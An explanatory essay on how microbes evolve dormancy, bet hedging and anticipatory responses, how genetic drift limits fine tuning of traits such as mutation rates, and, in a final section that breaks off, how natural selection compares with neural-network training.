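In a 2014 experiment by Balaban's group, dormancy evolved to match the environment closely. Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues (*Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations*) exposed *E. coli* every day to a high dose of ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills growing cells. Between doses, the bacteria grew overnight in fresh medium without the drug. Starved cells placed in fresh medium go through a lag before they grow, and those still in lag when the drug is removed survive.

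Akst reports in *Evolving Antibiotic Tolerance* that bacterial populations exposed to ampicillin for three, five or eight hours each evolved a lag before growth just longer than their exposure. The change took as few as ten cycles and increased survival up to about a hundredfold. In every population, mutations that lengthened the lag spread to all the cells. The bacteria survived by growing later. They did not become resistant in the usual sense, because the concentration of ampicillin that stops their growth stayed the same.

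The match makes sense because resuming growth too early or too late does serious harm. Suppose two strains start in equal numbers, one resumes growth after 3.5 hours and the other after 5.5, and both then double every 30 minutes. Under a three-hour exposure, the first strain gains four extra doublings and outnumbers the second 16-fold by the time both are growing. Under a five-hour exposure, the drug kills the first strain's cells as soon as they start to grow. This optimum is much narrower than the broad peaks that experimenters have found for many protein levels.

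A dormancy trait can thus be both a hedge and a narrowly tuned optimum. It gives up growth to survive the drug, but the evolved lag protects only against exposures like those the population has already met. The three-hour strain should die in large numbers if the treatment lasts longer, and its late start is purely a disadvantage if the drug never comes. If a well-adapted population has evolved an internal model that encodes the statistical properties of its environment, as *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) describes, that model helps only while those properties stay the same.

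Random switching has the same weakness in a milder form. In the dormancy model with F = 4, the mixture that is best at p = 0.7 still grows at 0.06 per period if p falls to 0.5, although the best mixture for p = 0.5 would grow at 0.14. A population with the original mixture shrinks once fewer than 47% of periods are good. At p = 0.4 it shrinks by about 13% per period, while a population with 20% growing cells would still increase.

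Doctors might use this weakness by treating for longer than the bacteria's lag. National Geographic discussed the idea with Balaban and warned that keeping drug levels high for longer might encourage resistance. Drugs that kill dormant cells would avoid the timing problem, but none was close to clinical approval in 2014.

A population can be less dependent on one exposure length if its cells resume growth at very different times. *Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, a study from 2020, measured the lag of individual starved *E. coli* cells. The cells with the shortest lag largely determined how soon the population recovered, while those with a long lag provided tolerance to antibiotics. If 10% of the cells stay dormant for several extra hours and the others double every 30 minutes, the population's recovery is delayed by only about five minutes.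 Each cell still faces a trade-off between fast regrowth and survival, but the trade-off is far less severe for the population. In the study's evolutionary model, wide lag distributions evolved when selection favoured both fast regrowth and survival.

### Hedging or unavoidable noise

A mixture of growing and dormant cells would appear even if selection had never favoured diversity. Gene expression is noisy, and suppressing that noise strongly takes very many signalling events. Wolf and colleagues add that a circuit sensitive enough to respond to small signals also amplifies random fluctuations, so variation between cells may be a side effect of good sensing. Showing in a model that such variation is beneficial does not explain how it arose.

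In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons proposed six categories of evidence for bet hedging, ordered from weakest to strongest. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* applies them to fruit flies, which differ in how strongly they prefer light. The table compares that case with dormancy in *E. coli*, which is judged by the experiments above.

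| Evidence | Light preference in flies | Dormancy in *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| A trait that could spread risk | Yes | Yes |
| Measured variation in the relevant conditions | Yes; light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya | Little for natural habitats |
| A genetic basis for the amount of variation | Yes; strains from the two places still differ in the laboratory | Partial; mutations shift the distribution of lag times |
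| Known effects on fitness | Only suggested | Yes; dormant cells survive the drug but do not multiply |
| A geometric-mean advantage in a changing environment | No | Not clearly |
| A match with the predicted best amount of variation | No | A match in the timing of growth, but not in the amount of variation |

The evolved lag times do not meet the last two standards, because the drug came every day and lasted equally long each time. Conditions did not vary between cycles, so the same lag would have maximised both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. The experiment shows selection for good timing in a regular environment rather than for bet hedging in an uncertain one.

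*Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) cites cases that biologists have explained as bet hedging. They include switching that evolved in laboratory populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas* (Beaumont et al., 2009) and slow-growing yeast cells that are protected against stress (Levy et al., 2012). If switching evolves under a changing regime in the laboratory, that is stronger evidence that selection can favour it than a benefit in a model would be. Protection in slow-growing cells shows that variation affects survival, but this would also be true if selection merely tolerated the variation.

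None of these cases establishes bet hedging in nature. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* notes that actual cases in the wild remain hard to identify.

Noise and hedging are also compatible, because selection can use noise that it cannot remove. Suppose a protein's level follows a bell curve across cells, and cells above some threshold become dormant. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean makes 2.3% of cells dormant, and one at three standard deviations makes 0.13% dormant. A mutation that moves the threshold could therefore tune the dormant fraction without changing the noise. To look for such tuning, experimenters could let populations evolve with an antibiotic that arrives at random, in 5% of periods for some populations and 20% for others. If growing cells doubled in each drug-free period, the dormancy model predicts dormant fractions of 10% and 40%. If dormancy were only unselected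 noise, we would not expect the populations to diverge in this way.

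## Anticipating change: learned-looking responses in microbes

Random switching suits changes that come without warning, but cells can anticipate many changes because certain conditions tend to follow others. In anticipatory regulation, a cell responds to one signal by preparing for a different condition that usually follows. This response can look like a mistake in the short run. For example, *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) describes a microbe that switches on its iron-scavenging machinery while iron is abundant.

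The heat sensor in the messenger RNA for σ32 also acts early, but it responds to heat, which itself unfolds the proteins. An anticipatory response relies on a signal that need not cause the later condition. Selection builds up the connection over generations by favouring lineages whose responses happen to fit the usual order of events, without any individual cell learning it.

### When preparing pays

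Let p be the probability that the second condition follows the signal, B the benefit of being ready for it and C the cost of preparing. Preparing pays on average if

pB > C.

Suppose a cell grows at 1.0 per hour, and making the extra proteins slows its growth by 1% for two hours. This reduces the logarithm of the lineage's size by 0.02. If the second condition arrives, the prepared cell starts growing on it 12 minutes sooner, which adds 0.2. Preparing is worthwhile if the second condition follows more than 10% of the time. With B and C measured on this logarithmic scale, following the rule also maximises geometric-mean fitness.

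A cell can also prepare partially. If half the protein gives three-quarters of the benefit, the average gains per signal are:

| Probability that the second condition follows | Full preparation | Half preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 0.20 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| 0.50 | +0.080 | +0.065 |

Half preparation is best when the probability is between about 7% and 20%.

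In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, Mitchell (2009) adds that a false alarm can burden the cell more than a correct one, because the cell keeps making useless protein for as long as the signal lasts. If the burden of a false alarm were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the break-even probability for full preparation would rise from 10% to 22%.

Preparing for a change does not always help. Mitchell used IPTG to switch on the *lac* genes of *E. coli* up to half an hour before lactose arrived. The prepared populations ended up within a few per cent of the unprepared ones, partly because cells already full of permease take in lactose too fast.

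### Warmth before low oxygen

When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria warm up at once but run short of oxygen only later, deeper in the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) asked whether warming alone prepares the bacteria for low oxygen.

They first showed by simulation that simple networks of genes and proteins could evolve this kind of behaviour. In one simulated environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals alone, but not after both together. Random mutation and selection produced networks that made the food-harvesting protein at the right time. Successful networks evolved in all nine environments tested, though not in every run.

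The researchers then grew real *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately. Warming from 25 to 37 °C and removing oxygen changed gene expression similarly, with a correlation across genes of 0.39. Warmed cells turned down genes for aerobic respiration while oxygen was still plentiful. The changes caused by ultraviolet light and osmotic stress hardly correlated with those caused by low oxygen (−0.06 and 0.11).

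The link also worked in reverse, with a drop in oxygen switching on heat-shock genes. Low oxygen does not come before warming, so this half of the response cannot be a prediction of warming. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cell combines the two signals as evidence of where it is.

Next they reversed the natural pairing, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than 50%. The correlation, measured 16 minutes after warming, fell from 0.53 to 0.19. The evolved cells' growth advantage over their ancestors was largest just after oxygen rose, when turning down respiration would do the most harm.

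This shows that the cell's chemistry does not force the two responses to occur together, but it is weaker evidence that life in the gut linked them. Warm water holds less oxygen than cool water, and the microbes in it use oxygen faster, so warmth and low oxygen may coincide in ponds as well. Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that some other feature of the natural environment could be responsible for the link.

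### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for cases where an earlier signal triggers the response to a later one, but not the reverse. *E. coli* in the gut meets lactose first and maltose, another sugar, about three hours later. In the experiments, lactose switched on the genes for using maltose, on average to a little over a third of full activity, but maltose had no effect on the genes for using lactose.

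Cells that had first grown with lactose grew slightly better on maltose. Mitchell compared them with similar cells moved to glycerol, to allow for the extra food that lactose had provided. Growing with maltose first did not help cells grow on lactose. Neither galactose nor sucrose could replace lactose as the signal, though sucrose is a weak control because this strain cannot live on it. The advantage was at most a few per cent (p = 0.02), so an independent repeat would be valuable.

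The association between lactose and the maltose genes weakened when it stopped being useful. In three populations that had evolved for 500 generations on lactose without maltose, lactose activated the maltose genes much less, although the cells still responded to maltose itself. Harmless mutations spread far too slowly to explain this change in three populations at once. Selection must have weakened the association, either because the early response was a burden or because mutations that improved growth on lactose happened to reduce it.

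Mitchell's model predicted a partial response like the one observed. But nobody knows how much the response harms or helps the bacterium in the gut, and Mitchell estimated the ratio of the two from the measured response, so the exact size of that response does not test the model. The assumed history is also open to doubt, because lactose comes from milk and maltose mainly from digested starch. A gut bacterium would meet them in sequence only in hosts that consume both, such as young animals during weaning.

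### Heat before oxidative stress

Winemaking exposes yeast to stresses in a fairly regular order. Fermentation warms the vat and produces ethanol. When the glucose runs out, the cells switch to respiration, which releases reactive oxygen molecules that damage them (oxidative stress).

Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild stress, then to a dose of a different stress that normally killed 99.5% of cells. For every pair tested, protection was stronger in the order found in winemaking than in the reverse. Mild heat followed by mild ethanol raised survival of severe oxidative stress about 58-fold. In the formula above, this makes B about 4, the natural logarithm of 58. With C still at 0.02, preparing would be worthwhile even if such a severe stress followed only one time in 200.

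Heat also switched on genes that yeast needs to withstand oxidative stress. Mitchell tested 29 strains, each lacking one of these genes. About 65% of the strains survived oxidative stress less well than normal yeast, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. This is good evidence that the genes do little for a cell during the heat itself. However, the heat killed only about 10% of normal cells, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

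### Short days before cold

The longest-range forecast known in bacteria concerns the seasons. In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) studied the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*, a photosynthetic bacterium. They kept cells at a constant 30 °C for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light per day, then put them on ice. Two to three times as many cells survived after 8-hour days as after 12- or 16-hour days.

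The response took about four days, or more than three generations, to develop fully. In nature, temperatures fall one to two months after the days shorten, so the response benefits distant descendants of the cells that first respond.

At each of three light intensities, normal cells survived cold better after short days than after long ones. Short days also provide less light in total, and cells survived better after dim light than after bright. However, mutants without the genes for the daily clock responded to intensity but not to day length, so the response to day length depends on measuring time.

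Short days made the cells change their membrane fats in a way that keeps membranes fluid in the cold. A day at 20 °C had the same effect, and it protected long-day cells about as well as short days alone protected other cells. Cells given both were better protected than cells given either one, so anticipating cold from day length adds protection beyond a direct response to cooling.

*Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* notes that biologists have studied the photoperiodic response in only one bacterial species and do not yet know its mechanism. No one has yet shown that the response raises fitness over a real winter, or that selection would remove it if day length stopped predicting cold.

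### Forecast or by-product

Each of these responses could have a simpler explanation than anticipation. One regulator might respond to both conditions, or the breakdown of one sugar might happen to activate the genes for another. Experiments in which two responses evolve to separate show that the connection between them can change, but not that selection created it. A one-way response that matches the order in which the conditions occur in nature is better evidence of selection, although some one-way connections would match that order by chance.

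General stress protection is harder to exclude. *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* reports that warming *E. coli* to 37 °C lowers the expression of respiration genes, as Tagkopoulos's group had seen, and raises the expression of acid-resistance genes. But warming also activates general stress genes that depend on RpoS, which may be part of preparing for the gut or an ordinary reaction to a sudden change. The osmotic-stress control is evidence against a purely general response, but the response could still be partly general.

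The yeast work also used osmotic stress as a control, and it gave almost no protection against oxidative stress. This rules out a response that any stress would trigger. But it also fits poorly with the forecasting account, because grape juice is so sugary that the sequence starts with osmotic stress. Perhaps osmotic stress comes too early for yeast to benefit from preparing for oxidative stress at that point.

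The link between lactose and the maltose response might also be a historical accident that has never done enough harm for selection to remove it. Its rapid loss in the laboratory counts against this, since an equally harmful and useless link should have disappeared in the wild too. But the maltose response burdens a cell only when lactose is present, so even a useless link could last a long time if *E. coli* rarely encounters lactose.

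The most convincing test is to create a new association. Mitchell tried to do this by giving *E. coli* maltose before either lactose or heat for 113 daily cycles. No association evolved, but the populations exposed to heat became more resistant to it, with or without maltose. When a stress comes every day, permanent protection works as well as protection triggered by a cue, unless maintaining it is a serious burden when the stress is absent.

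A later attempt with yeast succeeded. *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (Institute for Systems Biology, 2017) reports that yeast repeatedly given caffeine and then a toxin evolved to use caffeine as a warning in as few as 50 generations. This shows that selection can produce such a response quickly, which makes the natural cases more believable. Evidence from *E. coli* is still thin. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which looked for anticipation among seven carbon sources, counts only two earlier studies reporting it in this species.

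None of these experiments varied how often the second condition followed the first. The cost-benefit rule predicts that if populations evolved with the second condition following the first 5%, 20% or 80% of the time, the response should appear only above a threshold frequency, and that a higher cost should raise this threshold.

### What foresight gains and risks

A useful cue removes some of the delay in feedback. Without a cue, in the glycolysis model with k = 3 and g = 0, there is some frequency at which ATP must swing at least a third as much as demand. A perfectly reliable cue that arrived a time T before each change in demand would multiply this minimum by e^(−zT). With z = 3 and T = 0.5, which is half the time the cell takes to use as much ATP as it holds, the minimum falls from 0.33 to about 0.07.

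The gain depends on the cue being right. After a false cue, the cell disturbs its metabolism for no benefit, and the harm depends on what the preparation involves. In the worked example, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.05 turns a gain of 0.08 per signal into a loss of 0.01, which a lineage could survive for a long time. Turning down something the cell still needs is more dangerous. If breaking the link accounted for the whole improvement in Tagkopoulos's reversed environment, the ancestors had been growing there at no more than two-thirds of the rate they could have reached.

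Feedback can limit the harm from a wrong forecast to hours. In the study of *E. coli* at body temperature, gene expression moved back towards respiration and growth four hours after warming, apparently because the cells responded to the actual conditions in the culture.

Some cues are also more reliable than others. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes yeast that prepares for the loss of a preferred nutrient when its level is low or falling. This cue is rarely wrong, because a nutrient that cells keep using runs out unless more arrives. Day length is less closely tied to the temperature of a particular lake. As the climate warms, days still shorten on the same dates, but the cold comes later or less predictably. Jabbur and colleagues think that cyanobacteria may evolve fast enough to adjust, but that the seasonal responses of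 organisms with longer generations could come at the wrong time.

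## How finely selection can tune a trait: the drift barrier

Selection cannot reliably favor preparing when the average gain is tiny, even though the cost-benefit rule for anticipation counts any gain above zero as worthwhile. Chance also affects which cells leave descendants, so a variant with a tiny advantage spreads or disappears mostly by luck. Biologists call these random changes in how common a variant is genetic drift. Drift limits how closely selection can fit a trait to its environment, even if the environment never changes.

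### Luck against advantage

*The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a textbook chapter, calculates that in a population of constant size, a neutral mutation (one that neither helps nor harms) carried by a single individual has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. An advantage of 10%, far larger than most mutations give, lowers that chance only to 33%. A mutation that survives its first generations may still disappear later, or may spread to the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

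The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealised population in which chance would act as strongly as in the real one. N_e is usually far smaller than the number of individuals because a few of them may leave most of the offspring, and a crash in numbers removes variants that do not return when the population recovers. A helpful mutation can also vanish because it arose next to harmful ones on the same chromosome. The chapter puts N_e at about 10,000 in some vertebrates and above 100 million in many bacteria, although an average bacterial species may have 10²¹ cells.

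In 1957 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the chance that a mutation reaches fixation. For a new mutation with a small advantage s in a haploid population of N individuals, which carry one copy of each gene as bacteria do, it is approximately

P = (1/N) · 2N_e s/(1 − e^(−2N_e s)).

A neutral mutation has a chance of 1/N, so the rest of the expression gives the effect of selection:

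| Effect of the mutation on fitness | Chance of fixation (neutral mutation = 1) |
|---|---|
| +10/N_e | 20 |
| +1/N_e | 2.3 |
| +0.1/N_e | 1.1 |
| −0.1/N_e | 0.9 |
| −1/N_e | 0.3 |
| −10/N_e | 0.00000004 |

Selection largely determines the fate of harmful mutations with effects well above 1/N_e, and drift determines the fate of mutations with effects well below it. Helpful mutations can still be lost by chance even when their advantage is large. One that speeds up growth by 1% has at most about a 2% chance of fixation, so it usually has to arise many times before it spreads.

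### Why improvement slows down

Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) argued that selection itself brings many traits to the point where drift takes over. Their example is an enzyme in a metabolic pathway. If E is the enzyme's activity and K is a constant that depends on the rest of the pathway, the flux through the pathway, as a fraction of its maximum, is

E/(E + K).

Suppose that fitness is proportional to flux. When E equals K, a 1% better enzyme raises flux by about 0.5%. When E reaches 99K, flux is at 99% of its maximum, and another 1% improvement adds only 0.01%. In a population with an N_e of 10,000, that advantage equals 1/N_e, so chance strongly affects whether the better enzyme spreads.

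Selection can refine an enzyme further in a larger population. With an N_e of 100 million, a 1% improvement gives an advantage greater than 1/N_e until E is about a million times K. Few enzymes could reach that ratio, because chemistry limits how fast they work and making more of them burdens the cell. The extra refinement would also hardly matter to the organism, since it would raise flux only from 99% to 99.9999% of the maximum.

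The point at which refinement stops also depends on the ratio of harmful to helpful mutations. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with advantage s is e^(2N_e s) times as likely to reach fixation as one with an equal disadvantage. If harmful mutations arise ten times as often as helpful ones, selection offsets the excess at s = 1.15/N_e; if they arise a hundred times as often, it does so at s = 2.3/N_e. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier, the degree of refinement at which the next improvement is too small for selection to overcome random drift.

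Hartl and colleagues list several exceptions to the enzyme argument, including changing environments, branched pathways and enzymes with a sharply defined best activity. K can also change as the other enzymes evolve. In the simulations in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, every enzyme in a pathway was the bottleneck for brief periods when mutations had realistic effects. An enzyme that selection has stopped improving may therefore come under selection again.

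For bacteria, the barrier is so low that drift explains little of the poor tuning described so far. A 10% error in a cell's *lac* protein level reduces its growth by only 0.13%, but that is still 130,000 times the threshold when N_e is 100 million. Drift is an even less likely reason for *E. coli*'s slow growth on glycerol. It explains the gap between the cell's sensing and the physical limit only if better sensing would barely improve growth.

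Very weak selection also takes a long time. A mutation with an advantage of 1/N_e, if it fixes, takes on the order of N_e generations. If N_e is 100 million and a generation lasts one day, that is several hundred thousand years, and the advantage would have to persist throughout. In large populations, changing conditions probably stop the fine tuning long before drift does.

### The mutation rate as a test case

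The best evidence for the drift barrier comes from how accurately cells copy their DNA. Lynch's *Evolution of the mutation rate* supports the idea that selection lowers mutation rates until drift prevents further reduction. Selection acts on accuracy indirectly. As Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues explain in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, a variant that copies DNA more accurately has an advantage because its descendants carry fewer harmful mutations. Without recombination, this advantage equals the number of harmful mutations the variant prevents per genome per generation.

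If a genome acquires 0.01 harmful mutations per generation, preventing a tenth of them raises fitness by 0.001. Once the rate has fallen to 0.0001, preventing a tenth raises fitness by only 0.00001. Selection can act on smaller advantages in species with a larger effective population size (N_e), so these species should have lower mutation rates.

Comparisons between species broadly support the drift-barrier hypothesis. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that mutation rates fall as effective population size (N_e) rises, and also as the amount of coding DNA rises. The second relation makes sense because a genome with more coding DNA suffers more harmful mutations at the same rate per base. *Mutation Rate and Effective Population Size of the Model Cooperative Bacterium* finds that, across 21 bacterial species, a tenfold larger N_e goes with a mutation rate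 about five times lower, and that this relation accounts for 82% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* finds a negative relation between mutation rate and N_e within all major groups of organisms.

Some species lie far from the trend. The fungus *Neurospora crassa* mutates repeated stretches of its own DNA during sexual reproduction. According to *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, its mutation rate per base is about a hundred times higher than any earlier estimate for a cellular organism. Several ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, have even lower mutation rates than their large N_e would predict.

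The relation is also less certain among closely related groups. Lafond and colleagues describe data from 55 vertebrate species in which mutation rates fell as N_e rose, even after correcting for shared ancestry. But N_e and the mutation rate both vary with generation time, and a later analysis by Weinstein and Roy found no independent effect of N_e. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, add that selection for accuracy in reproductive cells is stronger in long-lived species. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, the drift barrier is consistent with the large difference between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but it is less clear whether it explains the differences among vertebrates.

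A test with two yeast species avoids this problem. Baker's yeast usually has two copies of each chromosome and fission yeast usually has one, but both can live in either state. If selection maintains accuracy, each species should copy DNA most accurately in its usual state. Lafond and colleagues report that both do. This supports the idea that selection improves accuracy in the state cells usually occupy, but it does not show that drift sets the limit.

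### Does accuracy stop at the barrier?

*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* includes the time and energy that cells spend on proofreading and repair among the forces that act on mutation rates. Selection might then stop at the best compromise between accuracy and the time and energy it requires, well short of the drift barrier. Lafond and colleagues reply that such a trade-off is well supported only in RNA viruses. They also acknowledge that it would produce a similar relation between mutation rate and N_e, so comparisons between species cannot rule it out.

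The figures for *Myxococcus xanthus*, the cooperative bacterium in the 21-species comparison, suggest that drift is only part of the explanation. The bacterium makes about 5.5 errors per 10 billion bases copied, or about 0.005 per division in a genome of some 9 million bases, and its N_e is about 10 million. Even if only a tenth of the errors are harmful, a variant that prevented 10% of them would have an advantage of about 0.00005. This is 500/N_e, well above the barrier. Either such variants are very rare, greater accuracy has a drawback, or N_e overstates how effective selection is. The hypothesis therefore predicts the trend across species better than it predicts the mutation rate of any one species.

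More accurate variants seem to be available, at least when accuracy is poor. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that populations lacking one DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, and infers that cells have substantial spare capacity to reduce errors. But these populations started with unusually high mutation rates, so selection for accuracy was much stronger than in normal cells.

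A more basic objection concerns N_e itself. Biologists can seldom measure it directly, so they usually calculate it from the genetic diversity π and the mutation rate μ. For haploid species,

N_e = π/(2μ).

The mutation rate thus appears on both axes of the graph. Suppose something unrelated to drift kept diversity at 0.02 in every species. A species with a mutation rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would have an estimated N_e of 100 million, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁸ an estimated N_e of only 1 million. The graph would show a perfect inverse relation even if population size had no effect on accuracy.

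This possibility is realistic, because diversity varies only about tenfold between broad groups of organisms, far less than mutation rates do. Barton (2010), in *Understanding Adaptation in Large Populations*, argues that ordinary drift must be negligible in very abundant species, and that their diversity depends instead on occasional population crashes and on beneficial mutations that sweep through the population, carrying nearby genetic variants with them. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* counters that such sweeps also weaken selection against slightly harmful mutations, so a low N_e still has consequences.

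Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found that the rate of a different kind of mutation, the gain or loss of short pieces of DNA, also falls as N_e rises across 14 species. The calculation of N_e does not use this rate, so measurement error in μ cannot produce the pattern. But if species with low rates of one kind of mutation also have low rates of the other, the more basic problem would also affect this result.

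*Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* uses body size, lifespan, temperature and the amount of DNA at risk to explain about 93% of the variation in mutation rates, without including N_e. N_e could still matter, because larger organisms tend to have a smaller N_e, so body size may capture some of its effect. Experiments that let populations of different sizes evolve from the same ancestor would distinguish between the explanations better than more comparisons between species.

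### Complexity that nothing selected

If selection cannot remove slightly harmful changes, circuits could become more elaborate than they need to be. This matters to a dispute over why cells are so complex. In 2002 Marie Csete and John Doyle argued that most of the complexity in cells, as in advanced machines, serves robustness. They held that a much simpler cell could live in ideal conditions but would fail when conditions or its own parts varied. Lynch objected in 2007 that mutation, recombination and drift can produce elaborate gene networks without any selection for complexity.

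A gene might have two control sites, one that switches it on in heat and one that does so in acid. Suppose a copying error duplicates the gene. One copy then loses its heat site and the other its acid site, and neither loss does harm because the other copy still responds. The cell now needs two genes to do what it once did with one. Deleting either gene would harm the cell, so an experimenter might conclude that selection had favoured the more complex arrangement.

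Orkun Soyer and Sebastian Bonhoeffer reached a related result in 2006 by simulating the evolution of signalling pathways. The pathways grew larger than their task required, even though the simulation did not reward size. This can happen when adding a protein usually does little harm but removing one disrupts interactions the pathway has come to depend on. Pathways could grow this way in large populations as well as small ones.

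Drift is a better explanation for complexity in animals than in bacteria. A duplicate gene that slows growth by one part in a million is practically neutral when the effective population size (N_e) is 10,000. When N_e is 100 million, the same slowdown is 100 times 1/N_e, and the duplicate has almost no chance of fixation. The circuits of *E. coli* are therefore among the least likely to contain many parts that slow growth but that selection failed to remove, although parts that don't measurably slow growth could still accumulate.

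Complexity could also have a use other than robustness. *Signaling pathways as linear transmitters* examines three pathways whose complicated interactions produce an output simply proportional to the input. It suggests that the complexity may have evolved partly to achieve this, or to let one pathway behave differently in different settings. Ruling out robustness would not be enough to show that a circuit's complexity arose by accident.

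If weak selection is responsible, complexity should increase as N_e falls, but if robustness is responsible, complexity should increase with the variety of conditions a species meets, among species with similar N_e. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* (Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy, 2021) tested one version of the drift prediction and found no support for it. However, the study used estimates of the number of living animals, which can differ greatly from long-term N_e, and genome size is a poor measure of a circuit's complexity.

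A direct test would replace a complex circuit with a simpler one that does the same job in ordinary conditions. Experimenters would have to retune the simpler circuit, as Kurata's group did with their virtual mutants. If cells with the simpler circuit did as well as normal cells when the environment changed and when protein levels varied, robustness could not explain the extra parts. If they did worse only under those changes, the extra parts would make the cells more robust.

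That benefit could still have arisen after the parts did. To study how the parts originated, experimenters could start with the simple circuit and let large and small populations evolve in both steady and changing conditions. The robustness account predicts that useful extra controls will spread mainly in changing conditions, while the drift account predicts that useless ones will be more common in small populations.

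### When a lower, broader peak wins

Selection can favour robustness to mutation, even in a constant environment. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. At high mutation rates, some slower-copying programs outcompeted faster ones because mutations did less damage to their descendants. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

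Suppose a type multiplies by w per generation and its offspring acquire U new mutations on average, of which a fraction f are fatal. Its lineage then multiplies by

w · e^(−Uf).

Take a type on a high, narrow peak, with w = 2 and f = 0.9, and another on a lower, broader one, with w = 1.5 and f = 0.3:

| Mutations per genome per generation (U) | Growth on the narrow peak | Growth on the broad peak |
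|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.11 |

The type on the broad peak outcompetes the type on the narrow peak once the mutation rate per genome, U, exceeds about 0.48, and at U = 1 the type on the narrow peak dies out. At the mutation rate of *M. xanthus*, about 0.005 per genome, even a completely flat peak could make up for a growth deficit of only about 0.5%. Selection for flatness is therefore much more likely to matter in RNA viruses than in normal bacteria, which mutate far less often. It isn't needed to explain the broad peaks that experimenters have measured for many protein levels, because diminishing returns also produce broad peaks.

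Organisms can also evolve to make fewer errors instead of evolving to tolerate them. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* simulated the mistakes ribosomes make when building proteins. When the error rate could evolve in a cell with many genes, it fell so low that selection no longer noticeably favoured proteins that tolerate mistakes.

A flat fitness peak differs from a hedge against a changing environment. Bet hedging helps only when a bad period strikes many relatives at once, whereas mutations strike offspring separately. Selection favours the flatter type because its average growth, counting damaged offspring, is higher. Experimenters could tell the two apart by raising the mutation rate in a constant environment, which should favour flat peaks, and then varying the environment at a normal mutation rate, which should favour hedges.

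Extra protein stability could be an advantage in both treatments. It should help a protein tolerate more heat and more of the destabilising mutations that Leiby and Marx's bacteria seem to have acquired, so selection for either kind of tolerance could produce the other as a by-product.

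## Natural selection and the training of AI systems: where the comparison holds

Claus Wilke's digital organisms evolved inside a computer by random mutation and selection. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems arise through training, a different process that resembles selection in some respects. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about trained systems by studying evolution.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A computer calculates the gradient, which describes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step on successive batches of examples. Large language models, the networks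 behind chatbots, are first trained this way to predict the next piece of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Selection and training side by side

| | Natural selection in microbes | Typical training of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Many individuals differ through random mutation | One network changes in a calculated direction |
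| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | A loss or score that developers choose |
| What each step learns | A few bits per generation | A correction to every parameter from each batch |
| What resources cost | Waste slows growth | Waste does not matter unless the score includes it |
| Whether the environment responds | Neighbours compete, evolve and change the food supply | A fixed set of texts stays the same, but an opponent in a game may adapt |

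The third row contains the largest difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that all the information evolution accumulated about building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space. Selection also accumulates information slowly. If one in eight offspring survives in an asexual population, selection supplies at most three bits per generation. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in this respect than text prediction is, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per attempt.

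Resource use matters for specialisation. A cell that makes useless protein grows more slowly, but an idle part of a network does not raise the loss. Networks can still lose old abilities during further training, mainly because new learning changes parameters that those abilities used. This forgetting is more like antagonistic pleiotropy than like a cell ceasing to make protein it doesn't need.

### Two formal links

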